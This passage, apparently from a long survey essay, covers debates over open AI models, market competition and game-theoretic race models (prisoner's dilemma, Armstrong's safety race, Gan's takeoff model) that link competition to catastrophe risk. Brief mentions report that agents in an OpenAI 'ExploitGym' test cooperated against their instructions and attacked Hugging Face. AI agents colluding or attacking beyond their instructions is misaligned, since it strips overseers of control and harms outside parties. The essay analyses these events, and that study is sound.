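The blogger Scott Alexander attacked OpenAI's plan within days of its announcement. In his Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagines people in the 1920s who fear that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car and send instructions to every household, but a small mistake in building it blows up a hemisphere.

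In his serious version, Alexander imagines two scientists. Dr. Good tests an AI for as long as safety requires, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the research, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed. Alexander thought AI might improve suddenly because human intelligence had done so. By his account, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that Altman's reply depended on people being able to control their AIs. If they can't, giving everyone an AI does not create a balance of power among people.

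He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever came to a similar view. In an email that Willison quotes on his blog, Sutskever wrote that if progress was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal.

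Alexander has since withdrawn part of the objection. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) explains that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone run their own frontier laboratory. Training turned out to need so much computing power that people who download a model can use it but can't push it beyond the frontier. He estimates that the best open models are about six months behind, so if the leading companies learn to make their models safe, they will have six months to warn everyone about dangerous open ones. But he adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI (make it reliably pursue what people intend), so his point about control still stands.

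Altman's argument also depends on the AIs opposing one another when it matters. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test cooperated despite their instructions. Because they all belonged to one company, the test is weak evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate, but it is a reason not to assume that they would oppose one another.

### Sacks's evidence for a balance of power

In August 2025 the investor David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, announced on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". As he described them, these narratives predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others in the dust and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints his post, which makes several separate observations:

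- The leading models score similarly on benchmarks. This suggests that no released model had run away from the others. It says less about models that companies keep to themselves, and scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy.
- Companies keep leapfrogging one another, which Sacks thinks would be impossible during a rapid takeoff. That is evidence that no takeoff had begun by 2025. It can't exclude a later one.
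- Models are specializing in areas such as coding, mathematics and personality, so no single model is becoming all-knowing. This could be a lasting pattern, or it could reflect what each company chose to work on that year.
- Five major American companies compete at the frontier, which "brings out the best in everyone". The number of competitors is a fact about the market. Whether their rivalry makes them safer is the question in dispute, and he offers no evidence on it.
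- Open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Many customers will like that bargain, and it would reduce their dependence on a few suppliers. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, though, the missing 10–20% may be what counts.
- General models leave room for many specialized applications, so a single superintelligence won't capture all the value. That is a forecast about profits, and start-ups could prosper while depending on two or three models.
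- AI models are "at zero" in setting their own objectives, and need people to prompt them and check their work. After ExploitGym, this is the observation that has aged worst.

Sacks quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power among "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AI. But Sacks cautions that the race is highly dynamic and that the market may shrink to a few players once the investment boom ends. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* adds that early leaders in technology have lost to companies that did not yet exist, as older search engines lost to Google. The presence of five competitors today is therefore weak evidence about the next decade.

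### More testers and more defenders

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest case for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). The essay responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their developers. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that about a computer or a pen. If a government insists on a guarantee, he says, it will confine the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while people inside a few companies keep full access to the model.

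Howard argues that restricting access to powerful AI models would make full access very valuable. Rich organizations could train their own models, which he thought would cost about $100 million, an amount a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. Others could bribe an employee or steal the weights, which are easy to copy because they are just numbers. The restrictions would therefore keep the models from ordinary people without stopping the most dangerous ones. If everyone had the model, experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons could use its full power to find threats and prepare for them. Howard also argues that most people would use AI to create and to protect.

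He does want some regulation of how AI is used. He would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would require safety checks in advance for some connections. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he thinks society should secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but a smaller one than policing every computer.

Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes a similar case for openness. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) point out that security researchers can inspect open code for flaws. They quote a saying they attribute to Linux creator Linus Torvalds: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They also cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 78% of enterprise users said that open source improves security. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other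 founder, presents open models as critical for security and competition in a July podcast episode, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

The survey measures opinions, and the comparison with Linux is only partly valid. Nobody can read billions of weights line by line the way programmers read source code. Open weights do let outsiders study a model's internal workings and retrain it, which they normally can't do through a chat window, so some faults should be found sooner. The larger difference is in how faults are fixed. Linux users can install a patch after a volunteer finds a security hole. But if a tester finds that an open model will help with a cyberattack, the attacker can keep using that version even after the developer publishes a safer one.

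Openness protects people only if defenders find weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, and have the time and money to fix what they find. These conditions may hold for a large bank's software but not for a small hospital's.

Ramaswamy and Perault prefer to ask about marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what criminals could do with closed ones. They report that a US Commerce Department agency, the NTIA, examined this near the end of the Biden administration and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. The question is sensible, but the answer changes as models improve, and the agency was judging much weaker models than today's.

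Alexander is now neutral about open models. He treats their misuse as a recoverable failure, because he expects criminals to do billions of dollars' worth of damage with them and governments to then react, probably by banning them. He applies this reasoning even to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI will presumably double the deadliness of an attack before it multiplies it by a thousand, so a small attack should give warning of a large one. He concedes that AI might improve too quickly for anyone to attempt an attack in between, which would leave no warning.

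Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That premise has also become harder to defend, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test. Running a test is a kind of use, so a government that regulated only uses would still have to regulate what happens inside the laboratory.

### The danger of sole control

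Andreessen names statism, central planning, monopolies and cartels among his enemies. Verdon considers concentrated power one of the biggest existential risks from AI, particularly if the companies that control information ally with the government, and he wants a "separation of AI and state". Sacks thinks the most likely dystopia is a similar alliance of corporate and state power that would use AI for censorship. Howard warns that a board with the power to license frontier models could become the most powerful group in the world.

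Verdon explains the danger with an analogy from quantum computing, where engineers protect fragile information by spreading it over many components so that damage to a few doesn't destroy it. He wants to spread control over AI in the same way because people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". His example is OpenAI, where a few board members nearly brought down the company in November 2023.

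History supports this argument, since many governments with too much power have killed large numbers of their own people and no AI has yet done so. Verdon calls this a "data-driven prior" and contrasts it with fears based on science fiction. It is good evidence about governments but weaker evidence about AI, because AI systems that could act on their own at scale have existed for only a short time. Verdon also refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because he thinks society is too chaotic to predict, but that objection applies equally to his judgment that tyranny is much more likely.

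The argument also requires competition to prevent concentration, and its supporters disagree about whether it does. Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." Howard thinks AI markets tend toward centralization even without regulation, because a company with the best model can use it to build the next one, and a company with more users collects more data. He thinks licensing would make this worse. Verdon worries about concentration in hardware. In 2023 Nvidia dominated AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and ASML made the machines TSMC needed. Anyone who captured one of these companies could control much of the industry, no matter how many developers sold models.

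In 2015, Alexander used the history of markets to argue against OpenAI. He pointed out that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it. He also argued that the government could break up an AI company that became too strong, unless its AI could defeat an army before the government noticed. In that case, he thought it would be a mistake to give the research to everyone. A reader who shares Andreessen's faith in markets could accept all of this and conclude that a temporary monopoly on AI is no reason to panic.

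### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks Andreessen has turned economics into a faith. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, calls Andreessen's manifesto a credo for the "Religion of Progress" and counts at least 113 uses of "we believe". He says this religion teaches that profits and progress point in exactly the same direction, in a passage quoted in Jabberwocking's *Progress is good*. Hayek had written about a "religion of the engineers" that worshipped the state. In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell argues that Silicon Valley has kept the religion but replaced the state with markets and AI.

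The texts support him on at least one point. Andreessen writes that the center of an economy "knows nothing", which goes further than Hayek, who left room for experts and safety rules. Andreessen is also sure that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation will spiral upward forever.

Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. In an essay quoted at length in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he says he believes that delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful. But he also thinks AI differs from other inventions because it is a new kind of mind that might overtake humans. He concludes that people need to choose which technologies to speed up, since "the formula of 'maximize profit' will not arrive at them automatically". He calls this approach d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

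He favors technologies that make defense easier than attack. His model is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. If people can protect themselves, they need a powerful central authority less, so defense and decentralization support each other.

For d/acc to work, people have to recognize defensive technology in advance. That is hard with AI, because a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first. Somebody also has to pay for defensive technology. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, notes that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they contribute. He suggests something like a carbon price, but says Buterin largely doesn't specify how markets would need to change.

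Buterin has seen how hard it is for decentralized groups to deal with harm. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which uses many small donations to decide how to divide funding among public projects. After a dispute over money for Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that communities are much better at rewarding what they like than at agreeing on what to punish, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. An AI industry without central control would face the same problem whenever one developer endangered everyone else.

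Buterin and Verdon also expect different things from competition. Verdon thinks it will domesticate AI. Buterin argues that a civilization in which humans insist on control would lose to one in which they defer to machines, because the machines would be smarter and better informed. Nielsen finds this plausible but points to chess, where computers have long been far stronger than people but have shown no sign of taking over the world championship. In April 2026, Buterin and Verdon debated steering AI progress in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The organizers' summary in a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes e/acc as progress at maximum speed and d/acc as more careful acceleration that avoids both concentrated power and loss of control.

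### Who should inherit the future

Some e/acc claims are value judgments, which facts about markets cannot confirm or refute. Beff and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They want to help consciousness move into machines so that it can spread to the stars, and they describe following the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations.

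Someone who holds this view might not count the replacement of humans by machines as a safety failure. If an economist showed that competition was pushing people out of every important decision, a post-humanist could welcome the finding. Andreessen could not welcome it, because he calls the techno-capital machine pro-human and insists that people will remain the masters of technology. Verdon himself sounds milder in the Fridman interview, where he says that in the most likely future, people augment themselves with AI and live alongside machines.

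Even if thermodynamics favors growth, that does not settle what people ought to want, and they can still ask whether a particular kind of growth is good for them. A reader made this point in a comment on the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger organisms.

Other statements mix facts and values. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". How many people would die because of a year's delay is a factual question, though a hard one. A full estimate would also account for the lives saved if the delay prevented a disaster. But two people with the same estimates could still disagree about whether to accept a small chance of extinction in return for curing diseases sooner.

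Alexander also sympathizes with open models partly because of his values. He thinks people who own their AI might live like "free yeomen", while those who rent it from a company might be more like serfs. A person could reasonably accept some more risk of crime for that freedom.

### Who stands to gain

Many of these advocates would profit if governments took their advice. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, and its podcasts and policy papers carry a disclosure about its investments. Verdon's Extropic had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, and he told Fridman that concentrated chip production was a danger he was trying to fix. Sacks became known as a founder and investor before advising the White House.

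Frontier developers have interests on the other side, because customers have less reason to pay for a closed model if they can get nearly the same capability from a free one. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi doubts that the frontier start-ups could justify their valuations on their apps and infrastructure alone if Chinese open models succeed. Howard noted that many of the people who wrote the white paper he criticized had connections to OpenAI or Google, or to organizations funded by those companies' investors.

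These interests don't always predict what a company will say. In July 2026, more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to train or run a model, signed, but so did OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities.

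## Models in which competition lowers safety

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of the pessimists' argument that developers will cut safety to keep up with rivals. These models can show which conditions would give developers a reason to do so, and how much the number of rivals or the size of the prize would matter, but they can't prove that real developers will act this way.

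### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model has two developers, who each choose between working carefully and hurrying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents such a model for two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The same model can describe two companies.

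Suppose that finishing first is worth 10 to a developer and finishing second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, the careful developer's chance falls to 25%. Hurrying by either of them also makes a disaster more likely, which costs both of them 1. Their average payoffs, with developer A's first in each cell, are then:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
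|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A hurries** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. If B is careful, hurrying gives A 7 instead of 6, and if B hurries, it gives A 5 instead of 3. B is in the same position. Both therefore hurry and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether the game has this form depends on the numbers. Let W be the value of finishing first, L the value of finishing second, x the careful developer's chance of beating one that hurries, and c the shared cost of the extra risk. Abraham and colleagues show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

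(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

In the example the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is greater than 1. If the shared cost were 3, hurrying alone would bring only 5, so a developer would be careful if it expected its rival to be careful. It would still hurry if it expected its rival to hurry, because it would get 3 by hurrying and only 1 by being careful. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help.

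*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the real race is probably a stag hunt. Suppose that a rival has agreed to stop. A developer that goes on building has a probability p of causing a disaster and otherwise wins. If the disaster is D times as bad as winning is good, the developer does better to stop as well when

p > 1/(1 + D).

If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to remove the incentive to break an agreement to stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates such an agreement might hold without penalties. Each side would still need to know that the other had stopped, which the essay treats as the hard part. The argument undermines the claim that developers could never keep an agreement, but it gives no reason to expect restraint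 without one.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. The payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed, but they argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They also think people overestimate what the winner would gain.

In the game above, the prospect of even a terrible disaster doesn't deter a developer whose rival is already hurrying, because that developer loses c whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to deploy AGI. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race. This result depends on how a model treats risk. In the two-developer game, a second hurrying developer adds no danger. If it did, the size of c would affect its choice. In *Cooperating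 against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms race perpetually when risk is low but not when it is high.

Real developers also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose in every round whether to be careful or hurry, until one of them builds AGI. Both can then agree to be careful and threaten to hurry forever if the other breaks the agreement. The threat works if, before AGI arrives, both countries do better when both are careful than when both hurry, and if both expect many more rounds. If they think AGI may arrive in the next round, they have little future cooperation left to lose. Such an agreement is therefore most fragile near the end of the race, when the systems are most powerful.

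### How much safety a leader can afford

Developers can also be more or less careful, and some are better at building AI than others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, included both facts in a model that later researchers have often adapted. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities determine what happens:

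- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety**, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity**, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

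Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up gets s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, and its average payoff would then be about s − D. It will do this if

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, or total safety if D/e is 1 or more. If it chooses a higher level, the runner-up has a reason to take a bigger risk and pass it.

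With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so its AI has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for letting the leader win. The leader would then have to cut its safety, and both would keep lowering their safety until the leader reached 0.25.

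In this model, adding rivals also lowers expected safety. Suppose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, so that the leader's safety equals its lead. The capabilities of n teams divide the range into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The leader's lead is one of those gaps, so expected safety is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. It falls because the runner-up in a larger field is usually closer. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same result, a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and an 83% chance with five.

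Both teams in a two-team race would gain if they agreed to total safety and kept the agreement. Without it, before they know who is ahead, each team has an expected payoff of 1/6, which is half of the 1/3 chance that the winner's AI succeeds. The agreement would raise each team's expected payoff to 1/2.

Lower enmity also makes disaster less likely. In the two-team race, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. For companies, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) connects enmity with the advantage of moving first. A company may care less about losing if that advantage is small, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy it depends on. A windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits, might lower enmity because the losers would also get something.

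Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. In one example, two teams race with an enmity of 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2, which makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose total safety and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to reduce safety, whereas without any information it has to choose a level of safety based on the average race.

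Adding teams doesn't always raise the chance of disaster in this model. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. An optimist could reasonably cite this case, but it holds only if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams don't know about one another's progress.

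In Armstrong's race, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study races between states in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. They also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have a stronger reason to cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Armstrong's model therefore doesn't show that companies should always hide their progress from one another.

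### Splitting up the industry

In Armstrong's model, each new team brings its own capability, but when a large company is split into smaller ones, they may have to divide its chips and researchers among them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety reduces the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, some resources shift from safety to speed.

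A lottery gives some intuition for this. Suppose that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. A monopolist is already certain to win, so spending more doesn't improve its odds. If one of two equal firms spends 10% more, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. The relative gain grows with the number of rivals because they start with more of the total chance of winning, some of which the firm can take by spending more.

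Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which AGI becomes so dangerous that even a firm that reaches it can expect to lose rather than gain. The firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about extinction while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. They may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

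The same threshold affects what governments should do about resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk of doom, because the firms can devote more to safety as well. When there are many, it increases the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Supporters of decentralization want nearly the opposite, and the model leaves out the concentrated power that worries them.

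Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* analyzes players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if its level passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional players make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. In both papers, going from one developer to two is dangerous. Whether going from three to ten is also dangerous depends on how the danger arises, which nobody has measured for AI.

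### Gan's shared hazard and prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between AI labs. It covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

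During the takeoff, each month of using a powerful model carries some risk, and so does training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research gradually reduces both risks. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. With Gan's main set of numbers, the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra months add.

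One lab eventually wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. Three labs that arrive together each have a one-in-three chance, but if one arrives a year before the other two, its chance is 55%. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they had at stake.

Gan then works out when a lab would accept one more month of delay. The monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard. A risk of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. If every lab takes a month longer, the cumulative hazard falls by an amount V. Waiting a month for the labs' money reduces its value by a fraction r. A rule that slows every lab equally doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, so together the labs gain from the delay if V is greater than r.

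A lab that slows down alone gets a much worse bargain. If there are N labs, it removes only V/N of the hazard. It still waits the full month, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize. Let π be the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, and let κ measure how strongly the odds depend on a head start. The lab accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which makes the right side 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the 0.25% that would satisfy the labs if they decided together. The contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference.

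These are the main results:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

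Even a research share of 0.06% eventually amounts to a lot of computing power, because Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months and so grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. In the last row, a common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by only a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at nearly one in two.

Gan compares two, three and four labs while keeping the total hazard the same at any given research share, so the increase comes entirely from stronger incentives to hurry. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

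If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that credibly commits to caution, because they expect its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab has at stake apart from it, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. The prize must be worth more than three times that stake for rivals to slow down when there are three labs, and more than eight times when there are four.

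Forcing labs to do more safety research has a similar problem. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed. The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies for safety audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

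### If every lab published everything

Gan finds that one kind of openness would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab publishes each finding about capabilities immediately, all the labs work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then moves everyone forward equally, so it can't improve its own odds of winning the prize, and it weighs the same hazard and delay as the industry would. Each lab therefore accepts a month's delay whenever V is greater than r, and research falls to 0.06% of computing power.

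That result seems to support the advocates of open AI, but real releases fall short of Gan's ideal. Labs release their work after a delay, which gives them a head start, and they keep some of their research private, which restores the incentive to race. Gan's model also leaves out the problem that foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

An open-weight release may be particularly far from the ideal, because the developer gives away a finished model but can keep secret how it trained the model and what it is working on next. The theoretical model also cannot represent Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who downloads a careful rival's research and skips the tests, because all the labs in it spend the same share on safety.

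Gan doesn't claim that labs would publish everything voluntarily. A lab that held back one important finding while the others published theirs would get ahead, so complete openness would need enforcement too. Someone would have to detect secret research, which may be as hard as checking how fast each lab is moving.

### The numbers Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions, based on judgments in an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that labs race by spending half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to explain a race of that speed, and what would happen if the contest or the number of labs changed, but it can't show whether labs are racing.

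Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would reduce that chance to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. Labs under the common rule would spend 0.72% of their computing power on capability research, which by Gan's formula would make the takeoff last about 48 months. A racing lab would still demand 6.9 times as much benefit from a month's delay as the industry would, down from 33 times. The contest explains on average 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%, and the rest comes from each lab ignoring part of the hazard it creates.

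If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and each lab's small share of the hazard would be enough to make labs spend more than half of their computing power on capability research, even without the contest. People who think AI is fairly safe can therefore accept Gan's equations and still expect little benefit from a common rule.

The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress. If labs learned nothing from it, a longer takeoff would only add months with dangerous models, and neither racing labs nor labs following a common rule would slow down. Gan further assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a very capable AI that people still control could help make its successors safe. If that AI were the main danger, the calculation would leave out most of the risk.

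### What the models take for granted

All of these arguments depend on speed winning a large prize. In Gan's model, if a head start counted for half as much, three labs would use about 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The size of the real prize is uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to take over the world, while others think espionage would soon wipe out its lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms release AI too early when moving first is a big advantage, but that they may also wait so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

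Customers could also change the prize by refusing to buy from careless developers. Armstrong's model has no customers. In Gan's model, labs earn money from customers during the takeoff, but it doesn't affect their decisions. Neither model can therefore test the optimists' claim that buyers discipline developers.

The models also assume that safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and the firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model can spend more on safety only by spending less on speed. This assumption describes long testing periods before release quite well, but it describes less accurately the safety work that pays for itself by making the product more useful.

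Finally, a disaster caused by one company also harms its rivals. Even a company that takes every precaution can lose everything because of someone else's mistake, so caution protects it only partly. In one version of Gan's model, each lab takes into account all of the hazard its research adds, instead of a third of it. The labs still compete for the prize, but they spend only 3.1% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Ordinary product failures already work more like this version. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, its developer may lose the customer to a rival that the failure didn't harm.

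## Models in which self-interest or competition raises safety

Customers play little part in the racing models, but in other economic models they matter more, or developers have more reason to fear a disaster that would ruin them. In these models, a selfish company may take care even if no law requires it, and competition sometimes makes companies more careful than they would be if they chose their level of caution together.

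### The value of a good name

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the standard economic account of reputation, assumes that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In its model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, except to rule out the worst products. But they know who made each product, and if a company cheats one of them, they all hear about it and stop buying from that company. The company therefore compares what it would save by cheating once with all the future profit it would lose.

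Suppose an AI developer can save 10 by skipping the tests on a new model. Because it has a good reputation, its customers pay 2 a year more than its products cost to make, and it would lose this premium from next year onward if it skipped the tests. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, the premium is worth 2/0.10 = 20 today, so it runs the tests. If it discounts at 30%, perhaps because it may soon run out of cash, the premium is worth only 2/0.30, or about 6.7, so it skips them.

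Growth strengthens the incentive to be safe because a growing company has more future business to lose, which is encouraging for a young industry like AI. If the premium rose by 20% a year, it would be worth 2/(0.30 − 0.20) = 20 even to the impatient developer.

The premium is essential. Klein and Leffler show that if competition pushes the price down until it only covers the cost of a good product, companies always cheat, because they have no future profit to protect. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality. Customers who want good products must therefore pay what they call "protection money", and distrust anyone who offers the same quality for less. Market discipline thus needs enough competition for customers to be able to switch sellers, but prices high enough that sellers would lose future profit by cheating.

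High profits would normally attract new companies until the profits disappeared. Klein and Leffler argue that companies instead compete by spending on things such as advertising or an expensive sign, which leaves them with only a normal return. They still have a reason to keep their customers, because what they bought loses its value when customers leave.

For reputation to work, a company must also expect future sales. If everyone knows when a company will make its last sale, it will cheat on that sale. Buyers will then expect only minimum quality, so the company has no reason to behave well on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Reputation can still work if nobody knows which sale will be the last. A developer that expected its next model to win the race outright might care little about repeat customers.

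### Faults that buyers cannot see

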